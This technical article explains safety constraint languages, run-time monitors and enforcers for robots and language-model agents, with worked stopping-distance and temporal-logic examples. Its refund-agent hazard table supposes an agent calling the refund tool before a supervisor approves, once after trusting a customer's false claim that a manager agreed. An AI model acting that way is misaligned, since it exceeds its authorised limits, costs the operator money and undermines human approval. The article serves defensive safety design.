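# Safety constraint languages and run-time safety contracts for autonomous systems

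## What safety constraints, monitors and run-time contracts are

A safety constraint is a requirement that a system must never break while it operates. For example, a delivery robot must never run into a person, a car must never come within ten metres of the car ahead, and a software agent must never refund more than the customer paid. A safety constraint language gives such requirements a formal meaning, so that a machine can check them. Engineers use a constraint written in such a language to build a monitor, a program or circuit that observes the system and reports whether the constraint holds. A monitor that can also block, change or replace the system's actions is called an enforcer. Much of the work concerns autonomous systems, which choose their own actions, and increasingly those in which a learned component, such as a neural network, chooses the actions.

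One example of an autonomous system is a mobile robot that carries boxes through a warehouse and must stay at least 0.5 m away from people walking there. Another is a software agent, built on a language model, that answers customers' complaints. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call to look up an order, ask a supervisor for approval, or issue a refund. It must not issue a refund above $200 without approval. The robot needs time to stop, so a correction at the last moment comes too late. The agent acts in separate steps, and a program between the model and the tools can check each call before letting it through, but it cannot block a refund once the money has left the account.

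### Why testing and proof beforehand do not settle the matter

Before a system goes into service, engineers can test it or prove from a mathematical model that it meets its requirements. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of autonomous systems depend on simulated scenarios and simplified models, so passing every test does not show how the system will behave on a real road. Very rare failures add to the difficulty. Commercial aviation requires developers to show that safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, and one aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly that many hours. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the one-in-a-billion figure as an example of why verification and certification are the largest barriers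 to autonomous control in safety-critical systems.

A proof covers every case of a model, but it may not hold for the running system. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) lists several reasons. The implementation may behave slightly differently from the model, library code may come without its source, and the proof may depend on assumptions about the environment that should be checked while the system runs. Learned components make all of this harder. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge some progress in proving neural-network controllers safe, but they judge that the complexity and changing nature of these networks often rule out rigorous guarantees. A proof is even harder for the refund agent, because it would have to start from a compact model of how a language model will respond to an arbitrary e-mail, and no such model exists.

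A run-time monitor checks whether the current execution has been safe so far, rather than whether all possible executions are safe. Leucker and Schallhart explain that this is usually easier to compute and that it works on black-box systems, because the monitor needs only the system's observed behaviour. Hobbs and colleagues build on this in run-time assurance, an architecture in which a monitor and a verified response bound the behaviour of the primary controller, an unverified component that normally controls the system. The response often comes from a backup controller, a simpler, verified component that takes over when necessary. The safety proof then covers only the monitor and the response, so it does not become harder as the primary controller grows more complex. Developers also need not repeat the proof each time they retrain a neural network used as the primary controller.

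The drawback is limited coverage, because a monitor on the warehouse robot gives no information about situations the robot has not yet met. The proof about the response still depends on a model of how the robot moves, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee lapses when the real machine deviates significantly from that model. They also present run-time assurance as a supplement to confidence in the primary controller, not a substitute for it. This matters in practice because a robot whose network outputs a command that would cause a collision every minute will run under its backup controller for much of the day, and the assumptions behind the proof have to hold at every takeover.

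### The basic terms

A trace is the sequence of states or actions that a system produces as it runs. For the refund agent, one trace is: look up order 17, request approval, receive approval, refund $240. A constraint can be checked only against what the trace records, so a constraint on amounts cannot be checked if the log omits them. What is recorded also affects what a constraint means. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, gives the example of a traffic light whose green phase must be followed by red. If "followed by" means "immediately followed by", a trace that also records a pedestrian pressing the button between the two breaks the rule. Similarly, a harmless lookup between approval and refund would break a rule that approval must come immediately before a refund.

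A predicate is a yes-or-no test on the current state or action, such as "distance is at least 0.5 m". In *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, Kannan, Kim and colleagues distinguish conditions, which are predicates over the state that stay true or false for a stretch of time, from events, which are instantaneous. When no new observation arrives, their monitor treats an event as not happening but a condition as keeping its last value. If a robot's range finder freezes after a safe reading, the monitor will keep treating the distance as safe indefinitely, so the designer also has to require fresh readings.

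Knowing the current distance correctly is not enough to tell whether the constraint will still hold a second later. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states that satisfy the constraint now, from the safe set, the states from which the system can keep satisfying it from now on. A car moving toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no braking can prevent the crash. The size of the safe set depends on the brakes and on the controller that applies them, so a designer cannot determine it from the constraint alone.

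Constraints on whole traces fall into two classes, which Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined formally. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its final state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property is a requirement whose every violation shows after finitely many steps and cannot then be undone. In symbols, P is a safety property if for every execution σ outside P there is some i such that the first i states of σ, written σᵢ, already rule P out:

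σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

where β ranges over all infinite continuations. "The agent never refunds more than $200 before approval" is a safety property, because the offending refund sits at a definite place in the trace and nothing later removes it.

A liveness property is a requirement that something must eventually happen, which no finite trace can refute. Formally, every finite trace α has some continuation β that satisfies the property:

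∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

"Every complaint eventually receives an answer" is a liveness property. A monitor can never report a violation of it, because the answer may still come however long a customer has waited. Adding a deadline, as in "every complaint receives an answer within 48 hours", makes it a safety property, because the trace shows a violation once 48 hours pass without an answer.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses the smallest safety property that contains P and a liveness property that excludes exactly the executions that are in that safety property but not in P. For the requirement "the agent closes every case, and never pays before approval", the safety part is the ban on payment before approval and the liveness part is the closing of every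 case. An agent that never issues a refund satisfies every limit on refunds, so safety constraints alone do not make a system useful, and something else has to ensure that the work gets done.

A constraint language is a language with a formal meaning in which engineers write safety constraints so that a machine can check them. Ordinary English fails here: "no more than $200 without approval" could refer to one refund, to one customer or to one day. In linear temporal logic, a common choice, one reading becomes

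G (refund > 200 → approved)

where G means "at every step", the arrow means "implies", and "approved" is a predicate on the case in hand. Bartocci and colleagues keep the text of a specification apart from the property, the set of traces that the text denotes. Several texts can denote one property, and a perfectly formal text can denote a property that nobody wanted.

A monitor is a program or circuit that reads the trace and reports whether a constraint holds, such as a routine that takes each range-finder reading and raises a flag below 0.5 m. At any point it has read only a finite beginning of what may be a very long execution. It can correctly report that the robot's distance constraint has been violated or has not been violated so far, but never that the constraint will always hold. Leucker and Schallhart therefore argue for at least three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive.

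An enforcer is a monitor that can also block, change or replace actions. For example, an enforcer placed between the refund agent and its tools can block a $240 refund and return a message that approval is missing.

A run-time contract is a pair of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the component, both checked during operation. The assumption is necessary because a person can walk up to a robot that is standing still, so no controller can guarantee a distance of 0.5 m unconditionally. A contract might guarantee at least 0.5 m on the assumption that people walk no faster than 1.6 m/s and keep away from a robot that has stopped. If someone runs, the monitor reports a broken assumption, perhaps before any harm is done, and the record later shows whether the robot or its surroundings departed from the contract. Leucker and Schallhart use "contract" differently, for a document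 that sets out obligations, rights and penalties between parties.

### Observing and intervening

Run-time verification only observes a system, while run-time enforcement also changes what the system does. Leucker and Schallhart restrict "run-time verification" to detecting violations or satisfactions of a property, and treat any reaction as a further layer. Bartocci and colleagues note that researchers disagree even about what "verification" and "monitoring" mean, and that some take "monitoring" to imply interaction with the system. A buyer therefore can't tell from the word "monitors" alone whether a product can stop an agent.

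Sarwar and colleagues illustrate the difference between a monitor and an enforcer with a car using adaptive cruise control. The car travels at 10 m/s, 95 m behind another that holds a steady 50 km/h, and the gap must stay above 10 m. The car's faulty controller accelerates at one, two and three seconds, cruises from the sixth second and accelerates again at the ninth. Without intervention, the gap eventually falls below 10 m, and a pure monitor would report the violation at that point. The enforcer applies a model that permits acceleration only when the gap exceeds 100 m. It delays the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, until the gap has grown enough, inserts a command to cruise at 5.22 seconds, suppresses the acceleration at nine seconds and inserts a deceleration at 10.67 seconds. The gap was still 79 m when the enforcer suppressed that acceleration. An enforcer has to act before the 10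 m rule is broken, because afterwards it is too late to prevent the violation.

A warning also depends on someone who can act on it. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a cockpit voice called out the altitude and then "pull up", while the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft, but the pilot could not respond. An automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller here was a human, but the architecture would work the same way around a neural network.

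Kannan and colleagues give similar reasons for letting a monitor trigger a response itself: operators may be too slow, may not understand the situation or may lack access to the running system. They add that no general theory exists for reasoning about the effects of these responses, although case studies have shown that they can be useful when a high-level model of the system is available. Mistakes are also more serious when a monitor can intervene. A false alarm, an intervention against compliant behaviour, can cause hard braking in traffic or the refusal of a legitimate refund, whereas a false alarm from a monitor that only observes would just make someone check a screen. Neither kind of monitor helps with a missed violation, one that it does not report.

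### Where the methods come from

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed reasoning about programs through the order of events in time, and reduced most notions of correctness to invariance (something holds throughout) and eventuality (something follows sooner or later). His examples all came from sequential and concurrent programming, but he remarked that the framework also covered programs that control robots. In the 1990s engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented it as a way to upgrade factory and defence systems while they ran, even if the new parts contained errors. Run-time verification became a field around 2000. Kannan and colleagues had begun their monitoring project in 1997 because proving programs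 correct in advance was difficult and monitoring had no formal framework, and they presented their tool for Java programs at the field's first workshop in 2001. From about 2024 researchers applied these ideas to agents built on language models. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an enforcer for tool calls, with a proof that each of its execution steps keeps a compliant trace compliant, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) cites Pnueli's paper alongside recent agent tools.

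### The steps of the work

Bartocci and colleagues divide run-time verification into specifying behaviour, generating a monitor and connecting it to the system. A team that has to put an enforcer into service, or judge one, has more to do:

1. Find the constraint by starting from a harm, such as a robot striking a person, and working back to a condition that sensors or logs can reveal.
2. Write the constraint in a formal language, and check against example traces that the text means what the team intended.
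3. State as a contract what the constraint assumes about its surroundings, such as how fast people walk or whether the order database is correct.
4. Decide whether a monitor can detect a violation from a finite trace, and whether an enforcer can prevent one with the actions under its control.
5. Generate the monitor from the written constraint and check that its code gives the right verdicts in time.
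6. Connect the monitor to a response, which may be a backup controller, a corrected control input or a refused tool call.
7. Test the monitor, the response and the assumptions together, and count the false alarms and missed violations.

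## From a hazard to a condition that can be checked

The people responsible for a warehouse robot usually know that it could injure someone. No sensor detects that an injury is about to happen, so they have to work back from the injury to a condition that the robot's sensors can detect early enough for a response to help.

### From a loss to an unsafe action

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system can cause harm. Older methods focus mainly on parts that break. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use a newer method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. Autonomous systems need this wider analysis because a planner that does exactly what its programmers intended can still steer a robot into a person.

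In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts list unacceptable losses and the hazards that lead to them. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the handbook's definition of a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Analysts then invert each hazard into a constraint, so that "the robot is too close to a person" becomes "the robot keeps its distance from people". In the second step, they draw the control structure, which shows what each controller commands and what feedback it receives.

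The third step is to examine every command, or control action, in that structure. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it, gives it when doing so causes harm, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too late or too soon. For the refund agent, the control action is a call to the refund tool. Failing to make the call harms a customer who is owed money, and making it for the wrong amount harms the company. A call before approval is out of order, and a monthly credit that nobody stops goes on too long. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI models, leaves causes and existing safeguards out of this step. That seems wise, since a team that starts from its safeguards is likely to skip the cases it believes they cover.

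Analysts don't ask why an unsafe control action might occur until the fourth step. They call each answer a loss scenario, and it often shows where a monitor belongs. The procedure takes a lot of work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that it needs experts and that engineers use it mainly where lives are at stake, as in aviation.

### Monitors for an emergency brake

In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) used the four steps to build working monitors for a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. A tracking module combines radar and camera data to estimate the distance and relative speed of the most important object ahead, which may be a car or a pedestrian. A braking controller uses these estimates to brake in three stages of increasing force. It also sends a status signal to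 a separate speed controller, which should then release the throttle. One of their chains from loss to monitored condition appears below, beside a similar chain for the refund agent.

| Step | Emergency braking | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A collision injures or kills someone | The company pays money it does not owe |
| Hazard | The gap to the object ahead is unsafe | A refund above $200 goes out that nobody approved |
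| Constraint | The car always keeps a safe distance | No refund above $200 goes out without approval |
| Unsafe control action | The speed controller applies throttle during emergency braking | The agent calls the refund tool before a supervisor approves |
| Loss scenario | The braking controller brakes but does not update its status signal | The agent believes a customer who writes that a manager has agreed |
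| Monitored condition | If deceleration exceeds a set limit, the status signal is not zero | At the moment of the call, the approval system holds an approval for this order and amount |

The monitored condition always includes the circumstances of the action. Gautham and colleagues point out that the same braking action can be safe on one road but too late on a snowy one. Similarly, a $240 refund breaks the rule only while no approval is on record.

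To test this chain, they injected a fault into the status signal that made the car brake and accelerate at the same time. Four seconds into the simulation, the gap had shrunk to 1.9 m, below the safe minimum of 2.4 m. A monitor at the braking controller had detected the fault much earlier, but two other monitors did not detect it at all. One checked the obvious rule, that the speed controller releases the throttle whenever the status is not zero. The faulty status stayed at zero, so the speed controller never broke this rule. The other checked the timing of messages on the car's internal network, and the messages arrived on time.

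In a second simulation, an attacker's messages on the network delayed the distance and speed data sent to the braking controller. This time the network monitor raised the alarm first. A monitor of the controller's behaviour checked that the car slowed down whenever the time to collision was shorter than the time needed to stop. It also detected the problem, but much later.

These results support placing monitors close to the causes that the analysis identifies. However, they come from two simulated scenarios, and the researchers took the injected faults from the same analysis that produced the monitored conditions. The experiment therefore cannot measure how many hazards the analysis missed.

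### The constraint set and the safe set

A monitor that checked only the 2.4 m gap would have reported the hazard once it existed. To act in time, a monitor has to check whether the system can still avoid the violation, and this is why Hobbs and colleagues separate the constraint set from the safe set. They write each constraint as an inequality φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 on the state x, which for a vehicle contains its position and speed. The constraint set is

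C_A = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}

For two aircraft that must stay 30 m apart, φ is the distance between them minus 30 m. Speed is part of the state but does not appear in this formula. An aircraft 31 m behind its leader and closing fast therefore satisfies the constraint, even if no turn, climb or descent can now prevent a violation. A safe set C_S is a part of the constraint set that the system never leaves once it is inside:

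x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⇒ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

Mathematicians call a set with this property forward invariant.

The car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour shows how much the two sets can differ. At 44.7 m/s, it will reach the wall in about 14 milliseconds. Stopping within two feet would require decelerating at about 1,640 m/s², or 167 times the acceleration of gravity. If the brakes and tyres can manage 10 m/s², which is good for a road car, the driver has to start braking 100 m before the wall. At that speed, every position closer than 100 m is in the constraint set but outside the safe set.

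Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest safe set that any permissible controller can achieve. For a complicated machine, engineers have to approximate a safe set by computation or derive one from a known backup manoeuvre. For a robot driving straight toward a stationary person, they can work out a safe set with school physics.

### Where the warehouse robot must start to respond

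Suppose the robot drives at speed v = 2 m/s and must stop at least d₀ = 0.5 m from the person. Its brakes guarantee a deceleration of a = 1 m/s², and they take hold τ = 0.3 s after the gap reaches the monitor's threshold.

During the delay the robot travels vτ = 0.6 m at full speed. Once the brakes hold, its speed after t seconds is v − at, so it stops after v/a = 2 s. Its average speed over that time is v/2, and it covers v²/(2a) = 2.0 m. The robot must therefore begin to respond at a gap of

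d = d₀ + vτ + v²/(2a) = 0.5 + 0.6 + 2.0 = 3.1 m

The monitor can check this at any speed by testing whether d ≥ 0.5 + 0.3v + v²/2, with d in metres and v in metres per second. Both d and v can be measured, and the other values are constants.

| Speed | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Gap at which the response must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.125 m | 0.775 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 1.3 m |
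| 2 m/s | 0.6 m | 2.0 m | 3.1 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.9 m | 4.5 m | 5.9 m |

While the robot brakes at exactly 1 m/s², the gap and the remaining braking distance shrink at the same rate. If the gap exceeds the braking distance by at least 0.5 m when the brakes take hold, it still does when the robot stops and the braking distance is zero, which is a simple case of forward invariance.

The constants need as much care as the formula. "Guaranteed" braking means braking in the worst case, with a full load, worn brakes and dust on the floor. If dust halves the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the braking distance doubles and the threshold rises from 3.1 m to 5.1 m. The delay has to include the time between two sensor readings, the computation time and the reaction time of the brakes. The formula assumes that the robot does not speed up during the delay. If the primary controller accelerates at 1 m/s² for those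 0.3 s, the robot reaches 2.3 m/s and needs a threshold of about 3.8 m. If a person is walking toward the robot, the threshold must also include the distance they cover, which the team can calculate only after assuming a maximum walking speed.

### Searching for rules that still let the robot work

The formula determines when to respond, but not which response is right or whether the robot can still do its job afterwards. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) describes and extends a method that addresses both questions, called the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF). Researchers at LAAS, a French National Center for Scientific Research laboratory in Toulouse, developed the method.

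The user first writes a constraint as a formula over variables that the monitor can observe. States that break the formula are catastrophic, and the model treats them as irreversible. Warning states are non-catastrophic states from which the system can reach a catastrophic state in one step. A speed limit needs a model with only three states: the speed is well below the limit, within a margin just under it, or at or above it. Because a robot's speed changes continuously, it must pass through the margin before reaching the limit. Masson sets the margin by a worst-case analysis that includes the monitor's detection and reaction time, as in the stopping-distance formula.

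The user also lists the interventions available to the monitor, with the effect and preconditions of each. Braking, for example, keeps the speed from rising into the next class, but only if the speed has just entered the margin. If the robot has been in the margin for a while, its speed may already be so close to the limit that the brakes would act too late.

A rule assigns interventions to a warning state, and a full set of rules forms a strategy. Masson requires two things of a strategy and writes them in computation tree logic, a logic for systems whose future can branch:

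AG ¬cata

AG EF s, for every state s that is not catastrophic

AG means "in every state of every possible future", and EF means "at some point in at least one possible future". The first formula requires that the robot never reach a catastrophic state. The second, which Masson calls universal permissiveness, requires that the robot can still reach every harmless state from any state it gets to. Without this second requirement, a monitor that never releases the brakes would count as a perfect solution.

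The program then searches for strategies by trying interventions for one warning state after another. At each stage it calls the model checker NuSMV to examine the model's reachable states, and it abandons combinations that cannot lead to a solution. Two versions of the search can prove when a model has no solution. A third is faster but can miss solutions.

### A robot for runway lights

Masson applied the method to a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of lights along airport runways. People do this work at night, typically between one and four in the morning. The robot carries a light sensor on an arm at its side, 15 to 20 cm above the lamps, and moves at up to 1.4 m/s. The operator supervises from the end of the runway and cannot see the robot.

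The hazard analysis used HAZOP-UML, which starts from diagrams of the messages between operator and robot and combines each message with guide words such as "no" or "other than". For example, "load the map" combined with "other than" describes the operator loading the wrong map, after which the robot may drive into a prohibited area. The diagrams contained 47 messages and 24 conditions, and the analysis produced 1,623 deviations. Of these, 226 had a meaningful interpretation and 97 had a severity above zero. These reduced to ten hazards. Operating rules covered five and mechanical design covered one, which left four for the monitor: excessive speed, a robot that cannot clear the runway, entry into a prohibited zone, and collision.

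Masson acknowledges that no method exists for turning such a hazard into a formula, and that this step depends on the user's expertise. The automatic search starts only after the user has chosen the formula.

Collision was the hardest of the four. The robot has to pass close to lamps but must keep away from people and vehicles, and its two laser scanners could not tell a lamp from a taller obstacle, so the design added a third scanner, mounted on the arm. At first, the only intervention was a full stop. This strategy was safe, but the robot could never measure a lamp because it stopped whenever it came near one. After several discussions with Sterela's engineers, Masson added a second intervention, which keeps the robot from turning further toward the lamps.

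With both interventions, a simple model with one obstacle and 16 warning states had exactly one solution. A more realistic model, with several obstacles in five zones around the robot, had 94 warning states. On this model, the thorough search did not finish in a realistic time, and the fast one ran for four minutes without finding a strategy. Masson then wrote a strategy by hand, based on the solution to the simple model, and NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and universally permissive. For models of this size, the tool was more useful for checking an engineer's strategy than for finding one. A final check found no conflicts between the strategies for the four hazards, such as a rule to stop and a rule to accelerate applying at the same time.

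The confirmation holds for the model, which assumes that people walk at no more than about 5 km/h and that low obstacles never move. A person lying on the runway might count as a low obstacle. In the introduction, Masson describes a 2016 accident in which a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre failed to detect a toddler who had fallen to the ground and drove into the child.

### Typical mistakes

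Teams often write conditions that no sensor can measure. The runway robot must be clear of the runway if an aircraft has to make an emergency landing, and the first plan was for it to drive off by itself. A monitor would have had to verify that the navigation, motors and battery would all last until the robot was clear. It could not measure the battery charge precisely, so the robot might have run flat on the runway. Masson replaced the plan with a condition that the robot must not move while its communication link is down. The operator then always knows where to fetch it, and the monitor needs only the robot's speed and the time since the last contact. The new condition relies on correct location data and on an operator who can reach the robot in time, and somebody has to check both. For the refund agent, "never pay a dishonest customer" has the same defect. It could be replaced with "pay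 only if the warehouse has recorded the return", which a program can check by looking up the record.

Leaving out the delay is an easier mistake. If the warehouse robot's designer adds the 2.0 m braking distance to the 0.5 m gap and sets the threshold at 2.5 m, the brakes take hold when the person is 1.9 m away. The robot needs 2.0 m to stop, so it hits the person at about 0.45 m/s. Setting the threshold at the constraint itself, 0.5 m, is far worse, because the robot travels 0.6 m before it starts to brake and hits the person at its full 2 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, leaving the delay out of the formula shortens the final gap by only 15 cm, so a cautious test at low speed may not reveal the error.

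The opposite mistake is a rule so strict that the robot cannot work. A robot that stops whenever anyone comes within 3.1 m, whatever its speed, is useless beside a packing table, although at 0.5 m/s it could safely approach to 0.775 m. Masson discusses a subtler case, a Kuka factory robot with an arm on a moving platform. The arm must not be extended while the platform exceeds a certain speed. When the monitor could only apply the brakes, it had to keep the platform below that speed at all times, even with the arm folded. Adding an intervention that keeps a folded arm folded produced a strategy that was both safe and permissive.

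The designers could also have accepted the slower platform if the job never required the higher speed. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* reports that the search often fails because the general requirement, that every harmless state stay reachable, is very demanding. The paper adds that users can instead specify the functions their robot needs. For the prohibited zone on the airfield, Masson required only that the robot be able to reach every harmless state from its starting state. Under this weaker requirement, a robot that stops at the edge of the zone stays there until a person moves and restarts it.

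When no safe strategy exists, relaxing the safety constraint is the most dangerous remedy. The Kuka robot also carried open boxes of parts, which it was not allowed to tilt too far. Its monitor could stop the arm from rotating but could not stop an already tilted gripper from picking up a box, so no safe strategy existed. The first remedy was to apply the rule only outside the storage area, because the industrial partner considered falling parts less dangerous inside it, where they would fall from a low height. Once the monitor was later given the ability to lock the gripper, the original rule could be kept.

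## Choosing a language and writing the constraint

A hazard analysis produces conditions in words, such as "keep 0.5 m away from people", which someone then has to write in a constraint language. These languages differ in whether they can express clock time, measured quantities, matching records and the response to a violation. One rule for the warehouse robot illustrates many of the differences: once the robot detects a person, it stays slow until a supervisor reports the area clear. The rule needs three predicates. "Person" is true at each step when the robot detects someone, "clear" is true at the step when a clear report arrives, and "slow" is true while the robot's slow mode is on.

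### Rules about the order of events

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies". A formula is true or false at a given position in a trace. The first four definitions below follow *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, and the fifth is a common addition.

| Formula | Reading | Holds at a position when |
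|---|---|---|
| X x | next x | x holds at the next position |
| F x | eventually x | x holds here or at some later position |
| G x | always x | x holds here and at every later position |
| x U y | x until y | y holds here or later, and x holds at every position before that |
| x W y | x weak until y | x U y holds, or x holds for the rest of the trace |

In LTL the warehouse rule is

G (person → (slow W clear))

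With U in place of W, the formula would also require the clear report to arrive eventually, which the robot cannot ensure. If the supervisor went home without reporting, a robot that stayed slow all night would violate the formula.

The meaning of a formula also depends on whether traces end. LTL originally assumed infinite traces, but logs are finite. On an infinite trace, G X slow means the robot is slow at every step after the first. No finite trace satisfies it, because the last position has no next position. Finite-trace LTL therefore has a second, weak next operator, which does not require a next position to exist. Finite traces can make rules shorter. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues give the example of a philosopher who must eat her ice cream before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, "whenever she wants to eat, she eventually eats" is enough. The infinite-trace version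 needs an extra variable for melting and several more clauses. A team has to find out which meaning its tool uses before trusting any formula that contains X, F or U.

Past-time LTL has operators that refer to the past. Y x means that x held at the previous step, O x that x has held at least once up to now, and H x that it has always held. The formula x S y ("x since y"), the past counterpart of "until", holds when y held now or earlier and x has held at every step after that. *Tempus fugit* (2026), on a game that teaches temporal logic, uses a variant with past operators and, as in run-time monitoring, evaluates it on a growing finite trace, which in the game is extended as the player moves through a level.

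In past-time form, the warehouse rule is

G ((¬clear S person) → slow)

where ¬ means "not". At every step, if the robot has detected a person and no clear report has arrived since, slow mode must be on. This looks like the LTL rule turned around, but the two give different results on the following trace.

| Step | Person | Clear | Slow required by the LTL rule | Slow required by the past-time rule |
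|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |

At step 4 a second person walks in just as the supervisor reports that the first has left. The LTL rule lets the robot speed up with someone in front of it, because the clear report immediately satisfies "slow W clear". LTL can express the safer rule as G (person → (slow ∧ X (slow W clear))), where ∧ means "and" and X is the weak next operator if traces are finite. Few people reading the English sentence would notice that they had to choose between these two rules.

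Past operators add no expressive power to LTL, but they often make a rule easier to check and enforce. The past-time rule depends only on events that have already been recorded when the robot chooses its speed. The monitor needs to store only one yes-or-no value, which becomes true when a person appears and false when a clear report arrives with nobody in view. The future form is more natural for obligations such as "every complaint receives an answer", where the triggering event comes first.

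### Clock time and measured quantities

LTL counts steps, not seconds. If a team writes a deadline as "within three steps" and later doubles the sampling rate, it halves the deadline without touching the formula. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches an interval of clock time to each operator. F[a,b] x holds at time t when x holds at some moment between t + a and t + b, and G[a,b] x holds when x holds throughout that interval. "Every complaint receives an answer within 48 hours" becomes

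G (complaint → F[0,48 h] answer)

The warehouse rule needs MTL if "slow" refers to the measured speed, say at most 0.5 m/s, instead of the mode. A robot driving at 2 m/s cannot slow down in the instant it detects someone, so it would violate the LTL rule every time. With a delay of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 1 m/s², it needs 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8 s. A rule that it can keep is

G (person → F[0,1.8 s] (slow W clear))

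although this version still treats a simultaneous detection and clear report in the unsafe way.

Signal temporal logic (STL) has the same timed operators, but its predicates compare measured signals with thresholds, so it can express how far a trace is from breaking the rule as well as whether it breaks it. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) defines this margin, called robustness, for linear predicates. If the predicate requires a weighted sum of the signals to be at least b, the margin is that sum minus b. The usual rules extend the margin to whole formulas. "Not" reverses its sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

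The stopping rule from the hazard analysis can serve as an STL predicate on the distance d and the speed v:

G (d ≥ 0.5 + 0.3v + v²/2)

The v² term makes the constraint nonlinear, so it doesn't fit that paper's linear predicates, but STL in general allows any function of the signals. At each sample, the margin is the distance minus the threshold.

| Sample | Distance | Speed | Threshold | Margin |
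|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.5 + 0.6 + 2.0 = 3.1 m | 0.90 m |
| 2 | 3.4 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.5 + 0.6 + 2.0 = 3.1 m | 0.30 m |
| 3 | 2.845 m | 1.7 m/s | 0.5 + 0.51 + 1.445 = 2.455 m | 0.39 m |

The "always" operator scores a trace by its smallest margin, which here is 0.30 m at the second sample. The robot is closest to the person at the third sample, but by then it has begun to brake. A yes-or-no monitor would report only that all three samples comply.

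A score of 0.30 m means that the verdict stays the same for any error in the distance readings smaller than 0.30 m. A speed error of only 0.13 m/s can change the verdict, because if the robot is really moving at 2.13 m/s at the second sample, the threshold is about 3.41 m and the robot is already in violation. The score also covers only the sampled moments. It becomes hard to interpret when a formula joins predicates with different units, because the smaller of 0.3 m and 2 °C has no physical meaning. Engineers usually divide each margin by a typical value first, and the choice of value affects which predicate determines the score.

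### Matching records, counts and sums

For the refund agent, the difficulty lies in the data. Suppose a supervisor approves $240 for order 17 and the agent refunds $240 on order 18. A rule that requires only "an approval at some earlier time" accepts this trace. First-order temporal logic adds variables and the quantifier ∀, "for all", so that a rule can require the records to match:

G ∀o ∀a (refund(o, a) ∧ a > 200 → O approve(o, a))

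For every order o and amount a, a refund above $200 needs an earlier approval of the same amount for the same order. However, the agent can still pay twice on a single approval, because the approval remains in the past forever. The team can close this gap by requiring that no such refund has gone out since the approval, replacing the part after the arrow with

Y (¬refund(o, a) S approve(o, a))

This monitor needs more memory than the one for the warehouse rule, which stores a single value, because it has to store every approval that the agent has not yet used.

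Plain first-order temporal logic has no sums, so it cannot express a limit on the total that the agent refunds in a day. In *Statically-Analyzed Stream Monitoring for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schwenger (2022) argues that temporal logics suit short, abstract requirements but are inadequate for complex quantitative ones. Ordinary programming languages can express any requirement, but their behaviour is hard to analyse in advance, and rewriting monitor code takes a lot of work while requirements are still changing. Schwenger's language RTLola is a compromise between the two, and researchers have used it on a test flight of an autonomous German Aerospace Center aircraft.

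An RTLola specification declares input streams, which carry data from the system, and defines output streams by formulas over them. The warehouse rule could look like this:

```
input person: Bool
input clear: Bool
input slow: Bool
output keep_slow := person ∨
   (keep_slow.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: false) ∧ ¬clear)
output violation := keep_slow ∧ ¬slow
```

The "offset" expression fetches the previous value of keep_slow, so this is the past-time rule written as a calculation. The default applies at the first step, when no previous value exists.

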